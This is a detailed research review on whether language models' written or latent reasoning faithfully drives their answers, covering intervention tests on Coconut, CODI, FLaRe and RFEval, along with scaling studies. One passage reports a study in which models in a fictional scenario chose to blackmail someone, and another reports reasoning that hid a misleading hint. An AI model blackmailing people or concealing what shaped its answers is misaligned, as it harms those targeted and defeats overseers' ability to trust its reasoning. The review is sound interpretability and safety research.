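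In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 3 and 10 were near the top of one projection, and 30 was first in the next. Later, 5 and 8 appeared together just before 40, and the last projection gave 70.

For problems that this model answered correctly, the search found the standard solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take input numbers from the question raised it to 93%. With the same allowances, the rate was between 65% and 71% for the Llama version of Coconut and both versions of CODI. Without the numbers from the question, the rate for those three models was 8% to 17%, because their latent states mostly contained results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

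As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions borrowed from other problems. These turned up far less often, only 2% to 8% of the time even when counting the best of five, so coincidence can't explain most of the matches. The baseline is somewhat too easy to beat, though, because a solution to another problem mostly uses numbers that aren't in the question. A harder baseline would combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way.

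The search also found a correct solution for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. This understates how often the right steps were present, because for these problems the search first required the correct answer to be among the ten most likely tokens at the answer position, which was true for only 46.5% to 56.0% of them. Among the problems that met this condition, the search must have succeeded on between 43% and 77%. So a model can represent every step of the right solution and still give a different answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that in these cases the model represented an incorrect solution more strongly.

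### Checking whether a decoded step follows the question

A search for known solutions can't explain a wrong answer that came from some other calculation, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a second method that doesn't need a solution in advance. For each latent state, it assumes that the most likely whole number is the result of a step, and lists the ways to get that number from the question and the earlier results. It then tests each possibility by changing a number in the question. If 30 came from 10 × 3, changing Carmen's 10 minutes to 12 should change the 30 to 36.

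They made three such edits for each possible step, using 460 problems with suitable numbers. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a complete chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when one successful edit per step was enough. The share fell to 84% when two edits had to succeed and to 67% when all three did. The first figure is lenient because the method moves on to another possible step whenever one fails, and so has many chances to succeed. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for the Llama version of Coconut.

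This is better evidence than finding 30 among the tokens, because the decoded number changes as it would in a real calculation. But the test shows only that the latent state changes with the question. The model might still get its answer directly from the question without using the 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also note that both designs learned from worked solutions, so models that learn latent reasoning in some other way may be much harder to read.

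### Does the answer follow the decoded value?

In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) test the connection between latent states and the answer by putting the latent states from one question into another. In their own system, FLaRe, one model compresses worked solutions into codes of eight vectors each. A second model learns to turn random noise into a code that suits the question, with each code produced in 20 small steps. This method is called flow matching, and the finished code is the latent thought. The second model then answers using the question and the thought, while a separate decoder writes the thought out as equations without access to the question.

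The first test measured how much of the reasoning could be read out of the hidden states. The text read out contained every intermediate result in the reference solution, in the right order, for 46.0% of GSM8K questions after FLaRe's first stage of training and 48.6% after its second. With vocabulary projection, the figure was 38.5% for CODI, 19.1% for Coconut and 7.8% for PCCoT, which refines all its latent states together in three rounds. A model that answered directly, with six pauses inserted before the answer, scored 3.8%. Random values scored at most 0.3% for any model.

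The figure for Coconut is low compared with the 65% to 71% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found, although both studies tested the same trained model. Ouali and colleagues counted all questions, not just those the model got right, used only the most likely token at each position, and accepted only one solution. The comparison between FLaRe and the other models is also somewhat uneven, because only FLaRe has a trained decoder. Ouali and colleagues note that this decoder can turn a rough thought into a well-formed solution. After the first stage, the decoder's text reached the correct answer for 61.3% of questions, while the model's own answer was correct for 55.3%.

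They then made an altered version of each of 824 questions by changing one number. In one example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21, but it is 19 in the altered version, where Ann is 8. The researchers ran the model on the altered version, saved its latent thought, and substituted it for the model's own latent thought when the model answered the original question. An answer of 19 would mean that the model followed the substituted thought, and 21 would mean that it followed the question.

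| Model | Kept the original answer | Followed the twin's thought | Neither | Followed the thought, if the model could solve both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.2% | 97.2% | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| Coconut | 29.5% | 7.3% | 63.2% | 19.2% |
| PCCoT | 20.8% | 27.7% | 51.6% | 62.3% |
| CODI | 19.8% | 31.8% | 48.4% | 68.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 8.7% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 15.0% | 37.3% | 47.7% | 76.1% |

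The last column is the most informative. The twins were often too hard for the models, and a model can't get the twin's answer from a wrong thought. Written reasoning also had an advantage in the other columns, because the researchers supplied correct steps instead of using the model's own. Among twins the models could solve, FLaRe usually followed the thought and Coconut usually didn't. This fits the early-stopping results, in which the Llama version of Coconut needed little more than one latent state on arithmetic.

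For the twins with a different intermediate value, Ouali and colleagues also translated the thought into text and checked whether it showed the twin's values. The first three columns below are their figures, and the last two follow from them:

| Model | Text showed the twin's values | Answer followed the twin | Both | Answer followed when the text showed the values | Answer followed when it didn't |
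|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% | 65% | 32% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% | 41% | 32% |
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 14% | 5% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% | 50% | 19% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 51% | 12% |

In every model, the answer followed the twin more often when the text showed the twin's values. Difficulty may explain part of this gap, since an easy twin is more likely to produce a thought that is both readable and correct. But the gap is large for FLaRe, which suggests that its decoded text usually describes something the answer depends on.

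FLaRe's figures for "both" are high mainly because its thoughts are easy to read. When the decoded text showed the twin's values, CODI's answer followed the twin more often than FLaRe's did. Ouali and colleagues say that in most of FLaRe's failures, the thought went wrong after the intermediate value. CODI's text showed the twin's values in only about 40% of the cases in which its answer followed the twin, so the answer often depended on information that vocabulary projection missed. A mismatch between decoded text and answer can therefore come from the decoding rather than the model.

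The text read out of Coconut's hidden states showed the twin's values almost half the time, but Coconut's answer rarely followed them. Reading only this text would give a much more favourable impression of Coconut than the twin test does.

FLaRe's second stage of training shows the same thing within one system. This stage trained the model on its own thoughts whenever the decoded text reached the correct answer. Accuracy and readability both rose slightly, but the share of solvable twins on which the model followed the thought fell from 91.4% to 76.1%. When the researchers gave the model a thought from an unrelated question, its accuracy fell to 5.9% after the first stage but only to 21.6% after the second. The model had become better at ignoring bad thoughts, which is useful but makes the decoded text a less reliable guide to the answer.

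### Readable information that doesn't explain the answer

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether readable latent states are specific to latent reasoning. They trained a control on the same schedule as Coconut, but replaced the hidden states that Coconut feeds back to itself with fixed "thought" tokens. The control can't reason from one latent state to the next as Coconut does. Yet its projections matched intermediate results in arithmetic problems more often than CODI's did.

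Hao and colleagues found that, on logic problems, the probability of categories that lead to the answer rose from one latent state to the next, and they took this as evidence that Coconut searches several paths at once. The probability also rose in the control, so the rise can't be evidence that Coconut's feedback loop carries out the search.

The readability of a model's latent states was also not a good indicator of how much the model needed them. When Aswal and colleagues removed the states on arithmetic problems, the control's accuracy fell by 5 points, from 26.4% to 21.4%, while CODI's fell by 16 points and Coconut's by 28. One variant of Coconut, trained with its curriculum partly out of order, did better without them, improving from 30.8% to 39.1%.

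These results mean that finding "30" in a latent state is not enough to establish how the model uses it. They don't refute Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who studied readable steps only on a task where the models needed their latent states. The control had also learned from worked solutions and may have calculated the intermediate results in its own way.

Information can also be present in the hidden states behind a *written* explanation without affecting its content. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to write an explanation followed by a short claim that a program could check, such as how the running time of a piece of code grows with its input. They added a simple classifier to predict the correct claim from the average hidden state over the explanation. They trained the model and the classifier together, which rewarded the model for making the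 correct claim easy to read from its hidden states.

On twelve kinds of claim about code, the classifier reached 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without this extra training. The explanations were still wrong. For a program that sorts a list, one model made correct claims about speed and memory, but its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In a follow-up experiment with three possible running times, about 18% of the explanations gave the right one, which is worse than guessing.

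This contrast is less surprising than it sounds, because Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether readable hidden states can correct the text. The explanations did not improve even when they increased the weight on the classifier up to 10,000-fold. The classifier's score depends only on the hidden states, so it never rewards the model for choosing better words, and it stops influencing training once it is nearly perfect.

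In a simpler artificial task, the readable information did affect the claim. When the researchers replaced the hidden states behind an explanation with those from another example, the claim changed accordingly in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the extra training. So the same kind of information can affect a model's claim in one setting but not its explanation in another.

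### Comparing a model's explanation with its hidden states

In the studies of latent reasoning, the decoded text is the only explanation available. When a model also explains itself in words, researchers can compare that explanation with the decoded text. The example of Ingmar Bergman and *Persona* comes from a project that Bhan and colleagues began in 2025 and that Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) revised in *NeuroFaith*.

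The questions need two steps, such as going from a film to its director and from the director to a country. The model answers first and then justifies its answer. A second language model picks out the linking person or thing from the justification, and the researchers look for it in text decoded from the hidden states at the end of the film's title. They call the explanation faithful if the link appears in at least one of those states. They also check whether the link is correct, which is a separate matter. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly, apart from the accuracy column:

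| Model and version of the study | Accuracy | Explanation gave the correct link | Link found in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 2025 | 24.7% | 91.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2026 | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2025 | 28.9% | 57.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2026 | 16.6% | 74.0% | 60.8% |

In the 2025 version, the explanations were often correct but seldom faithful by this measure. For about 40% of the correct answers, the explanation gave the right link but the researchers couldn't find it in the hidden states. Bhan and colleagues call the model in these cases an "explainer parrot", which repeats the expected explanation once it has the answer. The percentages are only approximate, because the study's five categories cover every correct answer and should total 100%, but they add up to 71.8% for the smaller model and 104.0% for the larger one.

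The share of links found in the hidden states roughly doubled in the 2026 version, in which the researchers switched from Selfie to Patchscopes, another method of turning hidden states into text. Accuracy also changed, so the decoding method was probably not the only difference. But changing the decoding method can't make a model's explanations more faithful. In 2025 the researchers had warned that they might be looking at too few hidden states, and a missing link is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

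Finding the link isn't conclusive either, because a model may associate *Persona* with Bergman whenever the title appears, even if the question is about the film's length. Asking about other properties of the same film would give a baseline for how often the director appears when the answer doesn't depend on him.

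## Does the prediction follow when the reasoning is changed?

Researchers test whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning by changing the reasoning or the question and checking whether the prediction changes to match. A supporting explanation or a readable intermediate result is not enough to show this dependence.

### Why agreement doesn't imply dependence

Wang and colleagues studied this with small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each training example has a problem, one written step and an answer. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. For example:

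2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because 18 − 19 = −1, which is 96 modulo 97. Call the three parts e₁, e₂ and e₃, let f₁ be the correct rule for getting from the problem to the step, and let f₂ be the correct rule for getting from the step to the answer. The study defines two kinds of faithfulness:

- Consistency-based: for every problem e₁, the model writes the correct step, f₁(e₁), and the correct answer, f₂(f₁(e₁)).
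- Intervention-based: the model writes the correct step for every problem, and it also answers f₂(e₂) for any step e₂ that researchers put in place of its own.

The second definition implies the first because it covers every possible step, including the one the model would have written itself. For that step, f₂(e₂) is f₂(f₁(e₁)), the correct answer.

A prediction that matches the written reasoning doesn't show that the model used that reasoning, because the model might work out the answer directly from the problem. Wang and colleagues call this skip-step reasoning. A skip-step model can write 18 − 19 and answer 96, exactly as a model that uses its written step would. If researchers change the step to 30 − 19, the model that uses the step answers 11, while the skip-step model still answers 96.

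Both definitions also require the model to be right. A model that wrote 17 − 19 by mistake and then answered 95 would fail both, even though its answer follows from that step.

The method the models learned depended on how many errors their training data contained. Wang and colleagues replaced some numbers in the problems and steps with random ones. When they corrupted few of the steps, the models learned to use them. Above a certain level of corruption, the models switched to skip-step reasoning. Models trained on clean data also learned to use the step, although either method would have given them perfect answers. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to learn simpler rules, since calculating the answer from the step takes one operation instead of the two needed to calculate it from the problem.

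The method could also change during training. When 10% of the steps and 1% of the problems contained errors, a model first used the step and later skipped it. In between, it spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers whenever the problem and the step disagreed. Wang and colleagues infer that prolonged training on worked solutions may make reasoning less faithful. Their models had three layers and only one step to learn, so this is indirect evidence about full-sized language models.

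### Changing the question in a logic task

Latent reasoning has no written step to edit, so Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) edited the question instead in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, using the ProsQA logic problems. Suppose the rules are that every wumpus is a rompus and every rompus is a lempus, and the question is whether a wumpus is a lempus or a gorpus. Changing the second rule to "every rompus is a gorpus" changes the answer from lempus to gorpus.

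For each edit, a program followed every chain of rules from the starting category to confirm that the new answer was reachable and the old one was not. This produced 405 pairs of questions from a test set of 500. In the other 95 questions, a second chain led to the same answer, so no single edit could change it.

Let x be the original question, x′ the edited one, A and B their correct answers, and ŷ the model's prediction. Contrast consistency is the share of pairs on which the model gets both questions right:

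CC = Pr(ŷ(x) = A and ŷ(x′) = B)

Counterfactual responsiveness considers only the pairs on which the model got the original question right:

CFR = Pr(ŷ(x′) = B | ŷ(x) = A) = CC / accuracy on the original questions

A model can have low contrast consistency just because it is bad at the task. Dividing this score by accuracy gives a better measure of whether the model's correct answers follow the rules.

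Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four ways. Counterfactual responsiveness was 0.725 with written reasoning, 0.166 for Coconut, 0.038 for CODI and 0.003 for a model that learned to answer without reasoning. The models ranked very differently on accuracy. Coconut answered 96.5% of the original questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the model without reasoning and 75.6% for the model with written reasoning.

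Because the questions have two options, a model guessing at random would have a responsiveness of about 0.5. Coconut and CODI scored far below that, so they systematically kept the old answer after the edit had made it wrong. Their answers must have depended mainly on features of the question that the edit did not change. The model with written reasoning had a responsiveness close to its ordinary accuracy, so it handled the edited questions almost as well as the originals.

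Even a high score wouldn't have shown that the latent states produced the answer, since a skip-step model could change its answer to match every edit to the problem without using its reasoning.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether Coconut failed whenever a question was altered. For 345 of the pairs, they made a second edit that left the correct answer the same. Late in training, Coconut answered 96.8% of these questions correctly, and 20.9% of those where the answer had changed, so general confusion can't explain the low score. But a model that ignored every edit would also do well when the answer stayed the same, so the control doesn't show that Coconut had taken the altered rule into account.

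### How Coconut lost its responsiveness

Coconut was much more responsive earlier in its training, which replaced another written step with a latent state every five epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Accuracy on the edited questions alone also fell, from 60.7% to 27.9%.

The last column of this table shows how often the model's answer changed when the researchers replaced all its latent states with random noise:

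| Epoch | Latent states | Accuracy | Pairs where the answer followed the edit | Pairs where the model kept the old answer | Responsiveness | Answers changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 198 | 42 | 0.72 | 10.1% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 220 | 41 | 0.68 | 6.5% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 128 | 157 | 0.38 | 6.2% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 104 | 240 | 0.28 | 3.8% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 65 | 326 | 0.17 | 0.0% |

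Responsiveness fell most at epoch 16, when the third latent state replaced the third written step. It fell by 31 points, and by 45 and 39 points in two repeat runs. The drop was largest on problems with three-step solutions, which had just lost their last written step.

Jin and colleagues trained another copy with two latent states for six extra epochs to separate the effect of this change from that of further training. Its responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69, then fell from 0.65 to 0.44 as soon as they added the third latent state. This is good evidence that removing the written step caused the drop.

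The responsiveness of CODI, which doesn't learn in stages, was below 0.01 for the first 18 epochs, so it had almost no room to fall. The same contrast appeared in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Coconut's responsiveness fell by 42.3 points over the corresponding stages (95% confidence interval 36.7 to 47.9) as its accuracy rose, while CODI was weakly responsive throughout. These were single training runs.

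### Replacing the latent states

Jin and colleagues interpret the decline in the share of answers changed by noise as an internal counterpart to the loss of responsiveness. In the Llama version of Coconut, the two measures correlated at 0.888 across ten points in training. But any two quantities that both decline during training will be correlated, and in GPT-2 the timing doesn't match well. When responsiveness fell by 31 points at epoch 16, the share of answers changed by noise barely moved.

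A more sensitive measure gave mixed results. The researchers measured how much noise lowered the log-odds of the model's answer on 68 pairs where the model followed the edit at epoch 15 but not at epoch 16 or 48. Between epochs 15 and 16, the median drop shrank from 1.71 to 0.58 on the edited questions but grew from 1.87 to 2.38 on the original versions.

Even when Coconut was responsive, noise in its latent states changed few of its answers. The remaining written steps probably accounted for most of its responsiveness. Jin and colleagues also exchanged the latent states of the original and edited questions at three points in training, and only 2 of 2,430 answers changed, which again suggests that the latent states had little effect. However, the model could still read the question, so it may have used it to recover from the exchange.

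Arithmetic gave the opposite trend, but only when the model had to produce a number. Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model on ordinary GSM8K problems and another on the same problems with two answers to choose from. During training, the share of answers that changed when noise was added fell from 31.6% to 10.1% on the two-option version and rose from 64.1% to 87.4% on the open-ended version. The percentages for the two versions aren't directly comparable, because a model reduced to guessing would still pick its original option half the time but would rarely produce the same number. This difference in guessing can't explain why one rate fell and the other rose.

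Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning on the two-option problems (86.8% compared with 82.8%), where its answers came to depend less on its latent states, and less accurate on the open-ended ones (35.6% compared with 44.6%). Early stopping had similarly shown that latent states mattered on arithmetic but hardly at all on logic. Jin and colleagues caution that the two GSM8K models also differed in their initial training, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

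Aswal and colleagues used controls to show that readable patterns in latent states don't explain a model's answers. They also tested the states' effect directly by removing all of them on ProsQA. Coconut's accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI's stayed at 80.0%. The control that couldn't pass information from one latent state to the next scored 95.4% with its thought tokens and 95.6% without them.

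A model that can manage without its latent states might still use them when it has them. To check, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one question, ran it again on a question with a different answer, and copied some hidden states from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the original output:

IE = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

KL measures how far a run's output probabilities are from those of the original run. A score of 1 means the copied states fully restored the original output, and 0 means they had no effect. On ProsQA, copying the states at the question restored much of the output, but copying the latent states restored none of it. On arithmetic, copying all the latent states together had a large effect in both Coconut and CODI, even though the model was given the wrong question.

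Aswal and colleagues nevertheless argue that the use of latent states is a matter of degree. They found the directions in each state that most affected the model's loss (its training error) and amplified them by up to 100 times. On ProsQA, strongly amplifying these directions changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. So the latent states can influence the answer even where the model can answer without them, though perhaps only at strengths that never occur in normal use.

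### Restoring some responsiveness

Jin and colleagues tried two changes to Coconut's training. In latent supervision, each latent state had to predict the first token of the category that its replaced step would have reached. In stage replay, about 30% of the training examples came from earlier stages and still contained a written step. The researchers tested each model with six latent states and again with two latent states followed by written steps:

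| Training | Accuracy, six latent states | Responsiveness, six latent states | Accuracy, two latent states | Responsiveness, two latent states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 0.101 | 89.5% | 0.101 |
| Latent supervision | 95.6% | 0.296 | 84.6% | 0.274 |
| Stage replay | 91.7% | 0.093 | 83.6% | 0.532 |
| Both | 95.8% | 0.282 | 88.0% | 0.555 |

Latent supervision nearly tripled responsiveness with six latent states and also raised accuracy. But responsiveness was still well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model usually kept its old answer. Stage replay helped only when the model could write its later steps, further evidence that responsiveness comes from the written steps. None of these models reached the 0.725 of the model that wrote out all its reasoning.

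### Inserting a flawed argument into written reasoning

When reasoning is written, researchers can edit it without changing the question. *RFEval* did this for 7,186 problems in seven areas. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with what it wrote without the argument.

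The comparison depends on the stance of each passage, meaning the answer that it supports. An output has *stance consistency* if its reasoning, explanation and answer all have the same stance, or if every change of stance comes with an account of what was wrong before. The inserted argument counts as part of the reasoning. There is *causal influence* if the insertion changed the stance of the model's later reasoning or its answer. If o is the output without the insertion and o′ the output with it, the faithfulness score for a problem is:

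RF = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′)

Here χ is 1 if the output is consistent, and κ is 1 if there was causal influence; each is 0 otherwise. A model must pass all three tests to count as faithful on that problem. The researchers score only problems where the inserted argument opposes the model's original reasoning, since otherwise there would be no reason to expect a change.

In the candle problem, a model would normally find that the candle burns for four hours and melts by 8 centimetres. Suppose the inserted argument uses five hours instead, which gives 10 centimetres. If the model continues the reasoning to 10 and answers 10, it is faithful by this measure, though wrong. If it continues to 10 but then answers 8 without comment, it is inconsistent.

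The score is less convincing when the model catches the mistake. If it immediately points out that 1:00 to 5:00 is four hours, and then reasons its way to 8, neither the stance of its reasoning nor its answer has changed. By the formula there was then no causal influence and the model counts as unfaithful, even though it read the argument, explained the error and gave an answer consistent with its reasoning.

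The researchers tested 12 open-weight models, which were faithful in 50.3% of the cases overall. The last two columns of the table show how much each kind of failure contributed to the unfaithful cases:

| Task | Faithful | Problems on which the argument opposed the model's reasoning | Failures from inconsistency after the insertion | Failures from lack of causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
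| Writing code | 24.2% | 63% | 29.2% | 51.4% |
| Mathematics | 28.1% | 87% | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Understanding a text | 51.7% | 91% | 63.6% | 25.3% |
| Reading tables | 57.9% | 75% | 66.3% | 19.4% |
| Reviewing papers | 58.0% | 47% | 55.3% | 22.1% |
| Logic | 58.3% | 74% | 68.3% | 25.2% |
| Legal decisions | 70.2% | 75% | 58.4% | 24.9% |

*RFEval* attributes the low scores for code and mathematics to silent corrections. A solution in these areas won't work until the error is gone, whereas a legal question may have several defensible answers. But code and mathematics are also the only tasks where lack of influence was the main failure, which would be expected if models often detected the error and returned to their original answer. The errors may also have been easier to spot. In a small sample of the inserted arguments, with 20 judgements per task, human reviewers accepted 65% for code and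 75% for mathematics as plausible and misleading, compared with at least 95% for every other task.

Faithfulness scores ranged from 73.3% for Qwen3-32B to 26.1% for Magistral-Small. Without an insertion, Qwen3-32B's reasoning, explanation and answer were consistent 99.1% of the time. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, consistency was 92.6% and faithfulness was 56.5%. Checking whether an explanation supports its answer would therefore make both models look more faithful than they do under intervention.

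The models also failed in different ways. When the gpt-oss models were inconsistent after the insertion, they usually dropped the inserted argument immediately without giving a reason. The Qwen models and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning more often accepted the argument in their reasoning, then gave an explanation or answer that didn't match it.

Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked solutions lowered the score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers note that such training usually rewards a correct answer whether or not the reasoning supports it. But it also rewards recovering from mistakes, which this score can count as unfaithful.

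Accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31) after the researchers controlled for differences between models and between tasks. The test's design makes a positive correlation less likely, because a model that coherently follows a flawed argument gives a wrong answer. Accuracy and faithfulness might be more closely related when models reason without interference.

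### Are these fair tests?

A model may not treat an inserted argument as its own reasoning. Outsiders generally can't write into a proprietary model's reasoning, so for two such models *RFEval* put the flawed argument in an earlier reply and asked the model to continue. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. GPT-5.1 often criticised the argument as something the user had written. That is a sensible response to an error in a conversation, but it is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.1 follows its own reasoning, and *RFEval* left both models out of its main comparison.

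Inserted text can also have too little effect because it doesn't fit what comes before it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with four models in a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Sentences that they wrote or took from other reasoning had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. They then had each model generate many continuations at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

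Part of this difference may come from content, because a sentence the model generates on the spot can refer to details of the situation. But if Macar and colleagues are right, tests with inserted text can underestimate how much a model depends on its own reasoning. They can also overestimate it when an inserted argument states its conclusion, because the model may copy that conclusion without following the argument, as Garcia found in corruption tests.

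Deleting or altering a single step is also a weak test. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that such changes rarely made a meaningful difference, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Macar and colleagues found that a deleted idea often comes back later in the reasoning, so they kept resampling until it stayed out. With this method, sentences in which a model planned the blackmail mattered more than the rest, while statements about its own survival had almost no effect on its decision.

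Researchers can change a model's weights instead of editing the text of its reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes experiments that use this method to make a model unlearn the information in a reasoning step, and then test whether its answer changes.

Another option is to keep the model's reasoning and change the question. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a misleading hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and put it after the same question without the hint. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the reasoning. So the reasoning influenced the answer without disclosing the hint that had shaped it.

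Replacing hidden states raises a similar problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how a mixture of two normal states can be abnormal. Suppose a model's normal states, plotted in two dimensions, fill a circle of radius r. If researchers combine the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point, the new state is √2 × r from the centre, outside the circle.

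An abnormal state is harmless if the later layers respond to it as they would to a normal one. But it might trigger computation that never happens in ordinary use, so that the model gives the expected answer for an unexpected reason. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produced abnormal states, though they don't conclude that their results are wrong.

This may explain an odd result from Jin and colleagues. In the Llama version of CODI, replacing the latent states with zeros changed 36.9% of the answers, while replacing them with noise changed 1.4% and replacing them with average states changed 0.4%. The zeros may simply have disrupted the model, so the 36.9% figure is poor evidence that CODI needed the information in its latent states. The same objection applies to the hundredfold amplification in Aswal and colleagues' experiment, and they acknowledge that interventions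 can push a model outside its normal range.

The objection has less force when an unusual replacement doesn't change the answer. If Coconut gives the same answer with noise in place of all its latent states, it evidently doesn't need what was in them. Jin and colleagues also replaced latent states with real ones from other GSM8K problems, which are more natural than noise but don't fit the question. Again, the share of answers that changed fell on the two-option version (from 33.3% to 11.3%) and rose on the open-ended one (from 88.7% to 93.2%).

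The ProsQA edits are the least artificial of these changes. The program that generated the original problems could have produced every edited set of rules, and the model with written reasoning performed well on them. Jin and colleagues accept that the edited problems might still differ from the training data in ways that made them harder for Coconut. But a model that had learned to follow the rules should have been able to follow them in both versions.

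## How do the scores vary with model size and family?

Many of the experiments so far used small models, which take little compute to train and are easy to inspect. The tests of latent reasoning, for instance, mostly covered GPT-2 and models of about a billion parameters, too narrow a range to show a trend. Studies of written reasoning cover a much wider range, but researchers disagree about whether it becomes more or less faithful as models grow, largely because they measured different things.

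### Unchanged answers in larger models

Lanham and colleagues compared chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on their eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They used the simplest form of early answering, in which a model answers each question once with no reasoning and once after its full reasoning. How often those two answers matched had closely predicted the results of their longer tests.

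As model size increased, the match rate first fell and then rose. On six of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often. On seven, it changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model.

Lanham and colleagues interpret the rise above 13 billion parameters as a loss of faithfulness. A larger model can often answer confidently without reasoning first, which leaves the reasoning little to change. They say the smallest models probably had high match rates because they couldn't use reasoning yet, since models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from it. They conclude that only models within a certain range of ability reason faithfully on a given task, so people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

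They checked this on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Each problem had 2 to 16 numbers of two or three digits. Larger models gave matching answers more often on every version, and models of the same size did so more often on the easier versions. This fits their account, but it would also happen if larger models could do more addition without writing anything down.

### Correcting for a preferred letter

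Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with its larger relative FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia models fine-tuned on human preferences (70 million to 2.8 billion). For n questions, the original measure is:

U = (1/n) × Σ 1{answer to x without reasoning = answer to x with reasoning}

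As before, the term in braces is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A high U is supposed to indicate unfaithfulness. But a model that can't do the task may choose the same letter every time, and then its answers will match whatever it writes in between. To measure this habit, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and asked again without reasoning. If x̃ is the shuffled question, the rate at which the model chooses the same *letter* is:

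N = (1/n) × Σ 1{letter chosen for x = letter chosen for x̃}

The normalised score is U / N.

The smallest Pythia model shows why a correction is necessary. On ARC-Easy, where most questions have four options, its answers with and without reasoning matched 100% of the time, but only 22.8% of them were right. On TruthfulQA, it scored 100% without reasoning because the correct answer in that dataset is always A. After the researchers shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to 26%.

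They also ran a version of the test in which the options appeared in a different order with and without reasoning, so that choosing the same letter no longer produced a match. These are the results on ARC-Easy:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers match, same order | Answers match, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 22.8% | 100.0% | 25.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 25.3% | 82.5% | 22.6% |
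| Pythia 410M | 25.5% | 90.9% | 26.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 26.6% | 39.6% | 23.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 28.6% | 31.8% | 27.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24.4% | 34.2% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.8% | 75.9% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.1% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.8% | 91.9% | 89.2% |

When the options stay in the same order, Pythia's match rate falls steeply as model size increases, much like the left side of the curve that Lanham and colleagues found. When the order differs, the match rate stays close to 25%, the rate for guessing. None of these Pythia models could do the task, so the fall shows only that the larger ones favored one letter less strongly. The small models that Lanham and colleagues tested may not have had this bias, but they are proprietary, so Bentham and colleagues couldn't check.

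Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the table, looks slightly more faithful than Pythia 70M, the smallest, before the scores are normalised, but much less faithful afterwards. Pythia evidently chose the same letter whatever the order of the options, so N is about 1 and its normalised score is 1.00 / 1.00, or about 1. Llama usually chose the right answer, and a random shuffle of four options leaves that answer under the same letter a quarter of the time. If N is therefore about 0.25, Llama's normalised score is 0.92 / 0.25, or about 3.7.

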